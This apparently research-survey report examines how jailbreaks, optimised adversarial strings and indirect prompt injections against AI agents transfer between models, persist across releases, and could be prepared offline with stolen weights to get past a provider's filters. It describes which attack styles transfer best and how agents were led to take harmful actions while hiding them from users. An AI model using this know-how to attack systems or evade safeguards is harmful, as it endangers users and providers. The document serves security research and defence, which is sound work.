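| At least one of four strings worked | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row counts an attack as successful if any of four attempts worked. For PaLM 2, the researchers also generated eight answers per attempt and needed only one of them to comply. No single short string worked on more than about half of the requests, and Claude 2 resisted almost every attack.

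The strings worked best on GPT-3.5, possibly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. That would fit the later finding that attacks transfer better between models with similar representations. The success rate on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then started to fall, which suggests that the strings were overfitting to their source models.

### Optimised strings on 13 open models

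In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the 2023 method with the same source models and tested the resulting strings on 13 open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They made three strings for each group of source models and averaged the results, instead of counting a request as a success if any string worked. A language model judged the answers. They measured the increase in the success rate, in percentage points, when they added a string to a request.

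The strings worked to some extent on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, though those from some groups of sources did not. The average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, even though the researchers made the strings using the same 25 requests as in the test, which made the test easier.

The developers of the most resistant models, Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling, had post-trained them with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The other models had received only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Meade and colleagues tried attack strings from 21 groups of source models and found almost no transfer to the two preference-trained models they examined most closely. Several of the fine-tuned models were much easier to attack.

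Three of the fine-tuned models started from the same base model as Llama 2 7B Chat, so pretraining can't explain why they were more vulnerable to attacks. One of them, trained on the chat model's answers, gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain harmful requests, compared with 0% for the chat model, yet optimised strings quickly overcame its refusals. A model can therefore learn to refuse plain requests without becoming resistant to attacks. But Meta's post-training also used different data, so the experiment doesn't show that preference optimisation alone made the chat model more resistant.

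Meade and colleagues also made strings directly on the preference-trained models, and these didn't transfer consistently either. Strings made on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. However, many of these strings hardly worked even on the model they were made on. Those made on the larger Llama 2 raised the attack's success rate on that model by only 4 points on average, so there was little success to transfer. Strings made on Vicuna are a better test because the search works well on that model, and they still failed on the preference-trained models.

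Meade and colleagues don't contradict the 2023 paper. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They claim only that the method doesn't reliably find a transferable string, not that none exists. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, has a more cautious title and calls the transfer "poor and inconsistent".

Newer search methods show a similar pattern. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), a string made on a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were higher than with earlier methods but still low.

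### Two competitions to attack AI agents

The best evidence about attacks written by people comes from two public competitions run by Gray Swan. The targets were AI agents, models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their own rules in 44 scenarios, and about 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on other models. They published a grid with 14 entries for 12 models, two of which appear at two reasoning settings.

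The lowest success rate in the grid is 5%, for attacks found on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and replayed on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The highest is 60%, for attacks found on Claude 3.5 Haiku and replayed on the same model. Between different developers' models, the highest rate is 58%. The averages below, calculated from the grid, show how much four of the models differed as sources and targets of attacks.

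| Model | Its attacks, on the other 13 entries | The other entries' attacks, on it | Its attacks, replayed on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 38% | 15% | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning (Anthropic) | 38% | 15% | 37% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 36% | 28% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 15% | 54% | 50% |

Attacks that broke a robust model usually worked well on others. Attacks found on o3 succeeded more often on seven other entries than on o3 itself. Llama 3.3 70B was easy to attack, but attacks found on it rarely worked on anything else.

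Across the whole grid, attacks succeeded 48% of the time when replayed on their source, 33% on other entries from the same developer and 29% on other developers' models. Zou, Lin and colleagues conclude that models from one developer share weaknesses, but the grid is only weak evidence for this. Attacks found on Claude models worked on OpenAI's models 35% of the time, the same rate as attacks found on other OpenAI models. On the Claude entries, attacks from other Claude entries succeeded 27% of the time on average, and attacks from o3 succeeded 28% of the time. The source's robustness seems to have mattered more than its developer.

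*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on the second competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its final answer to the user. The organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, from 41 scenarios, on the 13 models and two others.

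The overall success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B. Attacks again transferred much better from robust models to vulnerable ones than the other way around. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had broken the Qwen model succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates for the Opus attacks are imprecise because there were so few of them. The 44% rate, for example, has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

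The largest group of nearly identical attacks contained 63 successful ones, all written by one participant, that used the same fictional framing with only small changes in wording. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models.

The participant adapted the wording, so the general approach carried over rather than a fixed prompt. The 63 attacks also don't show success in all 21 scenarios on all 9 models. Each is counted only for the model and scenario where it first succeeded, so together they account for at most a third of the 189 combinations. Dziemian and colleagues see the group as a sign of a weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions. They also found four smaller groups, which covered between three and eight scenarios.

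### How the choice of attacks affects these figures

Only about 3% of the attempts in each competition succeeded, and the organisers chose the attacks to replay from those successes. The transfer figures therefore roughly measure how often a working attack carries over to another model, and are little guide to how hard it was to find one.

An attack could also qualify by succeeding once, perhaps by luck. In the first competition, only 48% of attacks worked again when repeated on their source model, so the 29% for other developers' models is better compared with 48% than with 100%. Attacks therefore succeeded about 60% as often on another developer's model as they did when repeated on the source model. In the second competition, the organisers ran each attack only once per model, which they list as a limitation.

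The average transfer rate also depends on which models the attacks came from. In the second competition, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for every combination of model and scenario, but there were few successful attacks on the most robust models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the source of 344 attacks and Opus 4.5 of 44, and 77% of all the attacks came from models outside the Claude and GPT families. If attacks from Claude and GPT models succeeded 60% of the time on some target and all others 20%, the competition's mix would average 29%, while equal numbers from the two groups would average 40%. An average over all the attacks therefore understates how often an attacker could succeed with attacks taken from the most robust models.

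The overall success rate of 2.5% on Opus 4.5 is too high as a measure of transfer because it includes 44 attacks that had already worked on that model, at least half of which worked again. Without those 44, the rate is 1.7% or less.

The reason attacks on robust models transfer so well is also unclear. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these attacks exploit more fundamental weaknesses. But they acknowledge that participants could find an attack on one model and then try it on others, which may have inflated the transfer rates. If participants mostly saved their best attacks for Opus 4.5, the ones that broke it may already have worked on several other models. The replays can't distinguish between these explanations.

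Some attacks in the first competition were conversations with several turns. According to the appendix of Zou, Lin and colleagues, the replay gave the target the earlier turns of the original conversation and had it generate only the last response. Those turns could include replies in which the source model had already begun to comply, an advantage that an attacker starting a new conversation with the target wouldn't have.

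### How much the target's defences matter

In July 2026, the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI compared four leading models under the same conditions. Its toolkit automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For each model, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

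| Model | Universal jailbreaks found automatically | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The most expensive models to break therefore cost at least 240 times as much as the cheapest. These figures aren't transfer rates, but if the toolkit tried the same combinations on every model, as FAR.AI's description suggests, then none of the 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 was also universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Some may still have worked on individual requests to those two models.

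The dollar figures apply only to attackers who use this toolkit without much skill. When experts steered the search, the number of universal jailbreaks rose to 385 for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the full report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI also held back some attacks, and says that finding no universal jailbreak in its tests doesn't certify a model as secure.

FAR.AI tested the developers' safeguards as a whole, but the organisers of the second agent competition asked providers to switch off filters and similar protections. An attack that transfers well between two developers' models in the competition might therefore fail against the second developer's deployed system.

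Defences can differ as much between topics as between developers. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute had still jailbroken every leading model it tested. A single transfer rate for a pair of models can hide differences between topics, especially if the test requests come mostly from less protected ones.

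### Attacks in ordinary language and optimised strings

Attacks written by people transferred much better than optimised strings, but human authorship may not explain the difference, because the experiments differed in almost every other respect. The agent competitions found substantial transfer between most pairs of models, while Meade and colleagues often found none with optimised strings. Only the competitions started with attacks that had already succeeded. They tested whether agents would take harmful actions, and participants had attacked strong commercial models directly, with feedback. The optimised strings came from small open models, and researchers chose them by how well they fitted those models.

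Many of the competition attacks contained imitation code or formatting that a person would never use in conversation. In the second competition, two of the three types that transferred best imitated technical formatting or a record of an earlier conversation. Attacks that imitated a model's own reasoning had the highest success rate in the competition but did slightly worse in the replays, perhaps because models write out their reasoning in different formats.

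The evidence better supports the narrower claim that optimising a string on a small open model is an unreliable way to attack another developer's well-defended model. Three papers using related search methods support this claim, and in the 2023 paper, transfer got worse as the search went on. An attack written in ordinary language without using a model's weights can't overfit to them in quite the same way, but it can still depend on behaviour specific to one model.

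A May 2026 review, *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, compared how well several kinds of attack transfer. The best had an average success rate of about 43% on other models. The review attributes this to the attack exploiting a tendency in how language models continue text, which many models share. This suggests that what an attack exploits matters more for transfer than whether a person could read it.

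Readable attacks are also easy for people and other models to revise. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models out of 100 for their resistance to jailbreaks. Gemini 3 scored about 95 and 96 on two sets of established jailbreaks, but only 20 against an attack that adapts to the target. GPT-5 scored 99 and 97 on the same sets and 75 against the adaptive attack, while Claude 4.5 scored at least 96 on all three. An attacker who can revise a prompt may therefore succeed on a model that resists nearly all attacks made for other models.

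Even in the 2023 experiment, attacks that at first failed to transfer to GPT-3.5 could usually be fixed by rewording the request. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request, leaving the optimised strings unchanged, and nearly all of them then worked.

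## Do attacks survive from one model release to the next?

An attacker whose jailbreak worked on last year's model can try it unchanged on the new release or search for a new one. Reusing the old jailbreak depends on persistence (whether the same attack still works), while finding a new one depends on fresh robustness (how well the release resists attacks made for it). A release can do well on one and badly on the other. Mitra compared successive generations of Google's open Gemma models and found that most of the jailbreaks that worked on Gemma 2 got nothing harmful out of Gemma 3, but that Gemma 3 was easier to attack with new ones.

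### Old attacks on four generations of Gemma

Mitra used an automated search to build a varied collection of attacks on each of four model generations, running the search with three random seeds per generation. Mitra then tested each collection unchanged on the other three generations, and a small language model judged the answers. In the November 2026 version of the paper, an attack counts as successful only if the model doesn't refuse and its answer is harmful.

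On average, between 12.3% and 33.7% of the attacks succeeded on the generation they were made for, and between 1.4% and 7.9% succeeded on another generation. Mitra replayed whole collections, including attacks that had failed on their source, so the second range isn't a carry-over rate. But the figures set an upper limit on that rate. Of the attacks made for Gemma 3, 33.7% worked on Gemma 3 and 2.4% worked on Gemma 4. Even if every attack that worked on Gemma 4 had also worked on Gemma 3, the carry-over rate would be only 2.4 ÷ 33.7, or about 7%.

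The limits are higher for the other upgrades in this table, partly because fewer attacks worked on the source.

| Attacks made for | Worked on their source | Replayed on | Worked there | Highest possible carry-over rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | Gemma 4 | 2.4% | 7% |
| Gemma 1 or 2 | 21.3% or 19.0% | Gemma 4 | 1.4% to 2.8% | 7% to 15% |
| Gemma 1 or 2 | 21.3% or 19.0% | Gemma 3 | 4.5% to 6.7% | 21% to 35% |

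The old attacks may not have helped. Mitra also sent each model 400 harmful requests without any attack, and got harmful answers 4.6% of the time from Gemma 4 and 11.3% from Gemma 3. Both rates are higher than those for the replayed attacks, but the comparison is rough because the mix of requests was different.

Many of the attacks probably depended on details of the generation they were made for, which would explain the low rates. If the rates were low because Google had trained each new generation to refuse known attacks, then attacks that worked on a newer generation should also have worked on older ones without that training. Most of them didn't. By the same calculation, at most 23% of the successful attacks on Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 1.

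### How the success measure changed the result

The first version of Mitra's paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. By that measure, 14% to 18% of replayed attacks worked on Gemma 4, and 44% to 46% worked on Gemma 3. The stricter measure that replaced it cut the transfer figures by a factor of 6 to 16, but the success rates on the attacks' original model generation by a factor of only 2 to 3. Under the old measure, the highest possible carry-over rate from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 would have been 20% to 26% instead of 7%.

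The correction probably affected transfer more because the search favoured attacks that got harmful answers from the source model, without regard to how other models would answer. Many replayed attacks therefore got a response, but not a harmful one. These attacks might still be a useful starting point for a new search, but Mitra didn't test this.

The 7% limit also depends on the judge. The larger judge confirmed 74% of the successes on Gemma 3. If only that share were real, and all the successes on Gemma 4 were real, the limit would rise to about 10%.

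The study also used only three seeds per generation, and the 2.4% transfer rate has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points across them. With so few seeds, a comparison between two generations can't give a p-value below 0.10, because there are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them are as lopsided as possible. Mitra therefore claims no statistical significance, and has withdrawn p-values of about 0.03 that came from a fault in the original code.

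The Gemma models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters over the four generations, and the last two accept pictures as well as text. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes from those of new safety training.

Some evidence from another model family suggests that attacks can persist. *REPRO* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal adaptation. The researchers didn't measure how often this happened, and an adapted attack doesn't strictly count as carrying over. General approaches may persist while the exact prompts stop working.

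### The same inputs on successive releases

Researchers can also give a fixed set of inputs to several releases and compare the overall success rates. This shows whether the set as a whole has become less effective, but not whether the same inputs succeeded each time.

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Over Time*, tested successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. Two of their three tests used fixed inputs prepared with other models. In one, the model had to classify text altered to mislead it. In the other, it had to choose between a correct answer and a plausible false one. For the third test, the team searched for jailbreaks anew on each version, so it measures how well each version resists new attacks, not whether old ones still work.

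Altered text remained effective against three successive versions of GPT-4o. *Robustness Over Time*, a 2023 preprint that Liu and colleagues have since updated with newer models, reports that the May, August and November 2024 versions lost 30%, 29% and 32% of their normal accuracy when the questions in a sentiment test were altered. The researchers believe that OpenAI didn't consider such inputs when it upgraded the model.

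In the test with false answers, the share of correct choices rose from 71% to 81% for factual questions between the May and November versions of GPT-4o, but fell from 74% to 60% for summaries.

A low score on altered inputs doesn't always mean the attack worked. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did very badly on altered text, but it also classified only 18.9% of unaltered sentiment examples correctly, compared with 87.4% and 74.2% for the other two versions, and it often ignored the required answer format.

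*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models, and later their successors, on the same 726 prompts, which 26 professional testers had written to get harmful answers. Half of the prompts were text only and half included a picture. People rated how harmful the answers were.

| Older model | Newer model | Success rate, older | Success rate, newer |
|---|---|---|---|
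| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

These rates are from the paper's appendix. The main text gives lower rates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but reports the same changes. It writes percentage-point changes as percentages, so its "10%" increase for Claude is a rise of 10 percentage points, which doubles the rate.

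The increase for GPT came entirely from prompts with pictures, whose success rate rose from 9% to 27%. The success rate of text-only prompts fell from 30% to 26%.

Ford and colleagues don't report which prompts worked on both generations, but if each prompt counts once, the totals limit how small the overlap could be. The two Pixtral rates add up to 117%, so at least 17% of the prompts worked on both models. That is at least 27% of those that worked on the older one. The Claude totals set no such minimum, because the rate could have doubled even if no prompt that worked on the older model still worked on the newer one. At least 10% of the prompts worked on the newer Claude model but not on the older one.

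Some of the increase for GPT and Claude may be due to how the team measured success. Seventeen people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones, so differences between the raters could look like differences between the models. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright far less often, and a long, cautious answer gives a rater more to mark as mildly harmful than a refusal does.

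### New attacks on new releases

Liu and colleagues' jailbreak tests measure more directly how well each version resists new attacks, because the three automated methods revised their prompts in response to that version's answers. The table shows the average share of attempts each version rejected, calculated from the preprint's results for the three methods.

| Model | Versions | Jailbreak attempts rejected |
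|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | June 2023, November 2023, January 2024 | 23%, 44%, 26% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023, November 2023, January 2024, April 2024 | 44%, 53%, 67%, 50% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024, August 2024, November 2024 | 18%, 32%, 38% |

GPT-4o improved with each version, but the last versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost much of their earlier gains. The open models had mixed results too. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the average for the versions trained to follow instructions rose from 58% to 65% in the smallest size and stayed at 55% in the largest. The smallest version of the newest Qwen model was harder to jailbreak than its predecessors, but the middle-sized version was easier.

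These rates partly reflect how often a model answers the questions even without a jailbreak. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rejected only 54% of the forbidden questions when the team asked them plainly, but 63% after one of the jailbreak methods reworded them.

A model that resists jailbreaks better can do worse at classification. The GPT-3.5 version that rejected the most jailbreaks was also the worst at classification. To test whether safety training could cause this, Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 20,000 safety examples. It then rejected more jailbreaks of all three kinds but did worse on three of the five classification tasks. They tested only one model, but the result shows that robustness in both jailbreaks and classification can change without a new pretraining run.

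More recent models have also become less resistant to attacks than their predecessors. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco compared three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests and two attack methods. One method used the model's answers to guide its search for a working prompt, and the other reworded the request once to make it more persuasive.

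| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the least robust overall. But under repeated search, the attack success rate for requests related to child safety fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1.

Much of Fable 5's advantage under repeated search came from giving no answer more often. It answered 56% of all attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among answered attempts, the search succeeded about 10% of the time on both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 12% on Fable 5.1. The gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 remained large for persuasive rewordings, which succeeded 0.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

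Franco used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, which could account for some of Fable 5.1's higher rates. Franco considers the evidence that the rates rose stronger than the evidence for how much they rose. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would show how much the change of attacker contributed, but nobody has done so.

Other releases are much harder to attack than earlier ones. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. The two models aren't necessarily successive versions from one developer. In the talk on jailbreaks, Davies similarly says that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. According to AISI, the effort is increasing only for certain models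 and types of request.

AISI measured the work needed to find a new attack. That work can be 40 times greater for a new release, but an old attack prompt can still succeed if the developer's improvements didn't affect it.

### Changes without a new name

A model can also change between announced releases. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change by the provider that noticeably affects users. The definition includes changes to filters and the system prompt, which may stop an attack from working even though the model's name and weights stay the same.

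Liu and colleagues looked for changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by testing them every week from late January 2024. To save time, they used only the fixed classification inputs, so the results don't show whether jailbreaks stopped working from one week to the next.

The only clear shift came in mid-February, when GPT-3.5's accuracy on both ordinary and altered inputs fell for three of the five tasks and rose for another. OpenAI's release notes show that on 16 February the company switched the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one, which explains the shift. The change was public, but a customer using the general name could easily have missed it.

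GPT-3.5 continued to fluctuate slightly after that, which Liu and colleagues think may reflect further small updates. The fluctuation is weak evidence of updates, because server load can also change the answers. GPT-4 barely changed, and its general name referred to the June 2023 version throughout the tests.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a more sensitive method that monitors the probabilities a model gives to its first token. The researchers checked 189 online model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes in 29 of them. Thirty-four of the changes involved models whose weights anyone can download. The provider may have switched to different weights, or just changed the software or numerical precision used to run the same ones. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details,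 and one of them said it makes changes regularly. Jailbreaks can all still work after a small shift in probabilities.

### What a version name leaves out

These studies compare named releases, but a name can refer to several models over time. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", for example, covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that only two publish a central list of the exact version each general name currently refers to. None gives outsiders a way to verify that they are using the model described in its safety evaluation. Chatbots are even harder to check, because none of the seven providers that run one discloses the exact version it uses.

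Even a specific model name can cover several checkpoints. AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview under the same name as an earlier one. The newer checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before.

An attacker could learn from an exact version name that the weights are the same as before, but not whether a different version has the same base model. That matters because Chang and colleagues found that attacks carry over less often between models from different pretraining runs than between models built on the same one.

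The size of the change in a version number is also a poor guide to how well attacks carry over. The success rate of persuasive rewordings changed more between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 than between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. That doesn't show whether Anthropic pretrained a new model, since post-training alone can change how a model responds to attacks.

The number of parameters is sometimes more informative. The four Gemma models range from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so none is just an earlier one with new post-training. Mitra's low transfer rates therefore describe transfer between different base models, and may underestimate how often attacks still work when a developer only repeats the post-training. Outsiders can't make this check for commercial models whose size is secret.

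## Would attacks made with stolen weights work on the owner's later systems?

Many attacks made with stolen weights would probably work on the owner's later models, as long as those models come from the same pretraining run as the stolen copy. If the owner pretrains a new model, the stolen copy will probably be only slightly more useful for finding attacks on it than any other similar model. Both predictions rest on experiments with small or openly available models. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether attacks made using a leading model's weights work against its owner's live service.

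### What a stolen copy gives an attacker

A thief who has removed the stolen copy's refusals doesn't need to jailbreak the owner's service to get harmful answers. But the thief may still have reason to attack the service, because it may run a newer and more capable model and because other people's AI agents depend on it. To make someone's agent leak their email, for example, an attacker needs a prompt injection that works on the model behind that agent. A copy of that model doesn't give the attacker access to the email, but it does show how the model reacts to an injection. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE still updates, notes that applications built on the same model share its vulnerabilities.

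MITRE's entry *Full AI Model Access*, the closest to weight theft, describes an attacker who has full knowledge of a model's architecture and parameters. Such an attacker may take the model and prepare attacks offline, where the owner can hardly detect the work, then choose when to use an attack they have already tested. RAND's 2024 report called planning for the aftermath of a theft important but focused on prevention.

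An attacker with a stolen copy can make as many failed attempts as their computing power allows, and they have no account that the owner could close. They can also measure what happens inside the model, so when it refuses a request, they can see how close it came to answering, whereas a customer sees only the refusal.

MITRE's catalogue also covers attacks developed on one model and used on another. It says such an attack will probably work if the two models are similar enough, but doesn't specify how similar they must be. It lists this technique only for predictive AI, such as classifiers, not for models that write text.

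### What the weights leave out

The weights don't include the system prompt, which MITRE treats as something an attacker has to extract separately. They also don't include the service's filters, monitoring or account controls. Any of these can stop an attack that works on the bare model.

A model's vulnerability to attack depends partly on the environment it runs in. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, prompt injection always failed in a restricted coding environment but usually succeeded within 200 attempts when the model was operating a computer. An attacker with only the weights would have to guess which of these environments the owner's service resembles.

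An invented example shows how private testing and a filter can work against each other. Suppose the provider has a 20% chance of closing the attacker's only account after each failed attempt. Against the model without the filter, an attack works 10% of the time if it was prepared without private testing and 80% of the time if it was chosen after private testing. The table gives the chance that each attack succeeds before the account closes.

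| | No filter | Filter that blocks nine in ten successes |
|---|---|---|
| Without private testing | 36% | 5% |
| After private testing | 95% | 30% |

Private testing still helps when there is a filter, but the attacker can no longer be sure that an attack will work. The example assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of passing the filter. If the filter always returns the same result for the same text, nine out of ten privately tested attacks would fail no matter how often the attacker repeated them.

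The weights also reveal little about how the owner made the model. In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a forum post on the motives for stealing weights, Banerjee argues that the weights show the architecture "but not much else", unless the developer trained the model on internal documents. In a later report, RAND treats a developer's algorithmic insights as a separate asset that is harder to protect because they are spread around the organisation. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of these secrets too. A thief might likewise have the deployed system's filters and system prompts.

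### Has anyone used stolen weights this way?

No one is publicly known to have used a leading model's stolen weights to attack its owner's service. The closest documented example is an authorised exercise at Microsoft, recorded by AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities. Microsoft's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, used a valid account to obtain the model behind an internal cloud service. The team searched for adversarial examples offline, then replayed them on the running service to help disrupt it. The exercise shows that this approach can work on a model that is still in use, but not whether it would still work after an update.

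By contrast, the attackers in the known AI security incidents of 2026 seem to have wanted money. In October, criminals broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited number of customer accounts. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, says the incomplete models included unfinished weights and that the attackers wanted access tokens to resell. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, also describes the group behind the first breach as financially motivated. None of these reports mentions anyone using the models to prepare attacks.

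In April, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos by guessing its location (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). They could use the model, which is different from having a copy of its weights. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The agencies were concerned that distillation copies a model's abilities, which doesn't require its weights.

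The lack of a public case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The owner might not recognise such an attack, because a prompt prepared on a stolen copy reaches the service as ordinary text.

On the other hand, attacking the owner's service may not be a common reason to steal weights. It isn't among the motives Banerjee lists, which include misusing the model without safeguards, selling it to another state and getting a powerful model before its release. Banerjee wrote the list quickly and asked readers to point out anything missing, so the omission is only weak evidence.

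### The same checkpoint, still in service

An attack has the best chance if the owner is still running the checkpoint that the thief copied. The model itself then gives each possible answer the same probability on the owner's system as on the thief's, apart from small rounding differences. About half of the successful attacks in the first Gray Swan competition failed when repeated on the same model, but a thief could find out which attacks had only been lucky by repeating them privately on the stolen copy.

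There is therefore strong evidence that attacks would carry over to the bare model. It is much less certain that they would work on the whole service, because no published experiment measures how many attacks its other defences would stop.

The thief's copy may also be imperfect, because the thief may compress the model to get it out of a data centre unnoticed. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compression could shorten the theft from months to days, but the thief would have to repair the damage to the model with further training. After 16-fold compression and repair, one small model lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training.

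Brown and colleagues evaluated the repaired models on knowledge and text prediction, so their results don't show whether the models refuse the same prompts as the originals. The repair includes new training to follow instructions, so the thief's copy has different post-training from the deployed model, even if the owner has changed nothing.

A checkpoint may not stay in service for long. DeepSeek released a new model under the name "deepseek-chat" about every two months. Some copies last longer, particularly on devices that their owners rarely update. MITRE notes that an attacker could test an attack once and then use it on many devices running the same model. A thief who takes a model before its release could have attacks ready on the day it comes out.

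### New post-training on the same pretraining run

If the owner trains the same base model again to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, many attacks should still work. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, a prompt that worked reliably on one model had a 75% chance of also working reliably on another built from the same pretraining run. Tan and colleagues also found that optimised attacks made on a pretrained model transferred best to models fine-tuned from it. One reason may be that further training leaves a model's internal representations closely aligned with the original's, as Gupta and colleagues found with a small Llama model.

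Chang and colleagues changed less between post-training runs than a developer would between releases. Only the order of the examples differed, while a developer can also change the examples and add recent jailbreaks. The team repeated the experiment with different safety data, but both models in each comparison had received the new data, so the result doesn't show how many attacks survive when a developer replaces one set of safety data with another. The team also left out the last stage of its post-training recipe, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

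A small change late in pretraining may matter too. Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues in which models whose pretraining differed only in the last 1% of the text refused differently, even after identical post-training. Weights stolen from an unfinished model, like those taken from Fireworks' customers, might therefore be a worse guide to the finished model than their shared history suggests.

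Post-training can also greatly change how easy a model is to attack, as Meade and colleagues found with models built on the same Llama 2 base. There is therefore good evidence that weaknesses from a shared pretraining run persist when the developer changes little, but only moderate evidence that they persist after a serious effort to remove them. All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

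### A new pretraining run

If the owner does a new pretraining run, an attacker with a stolen copy of the old model loses most of their advantage over an attacker with some other model. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, 61% of reliable prompts carried over to a model from a new run on the same data, compared with 59% for a model trained on different data.

Repeating a run from the same random seed didn't restore the advantage either. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models twice more from its original seed, and the prompts that broke the copies differed from those that broke the original almost as much as they did for models trained from new seeds. Tiny differences in the computers' arithmetic were apparently enough to change the result of training. So even a thief who also knew the training data and settings, and had enough computing power, couldn't expect to recreate the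 owner's next model.

The first Gray Swan competition fits this pattern: successful attacks worked only slightly more often on the same developer's other models than on other developers' models. Some of a developer's models may have shared a pretraining run, which would exaggerate this difference.

The absolute share of attacks that would carry over is harder to predict. Chang and colleagues used published jailbreaks, many written to work on more than one model, and counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Mitra's upper limits for Gemma, between 7% and 35%, come from attacks fitted to particular models and count only harmful answers.

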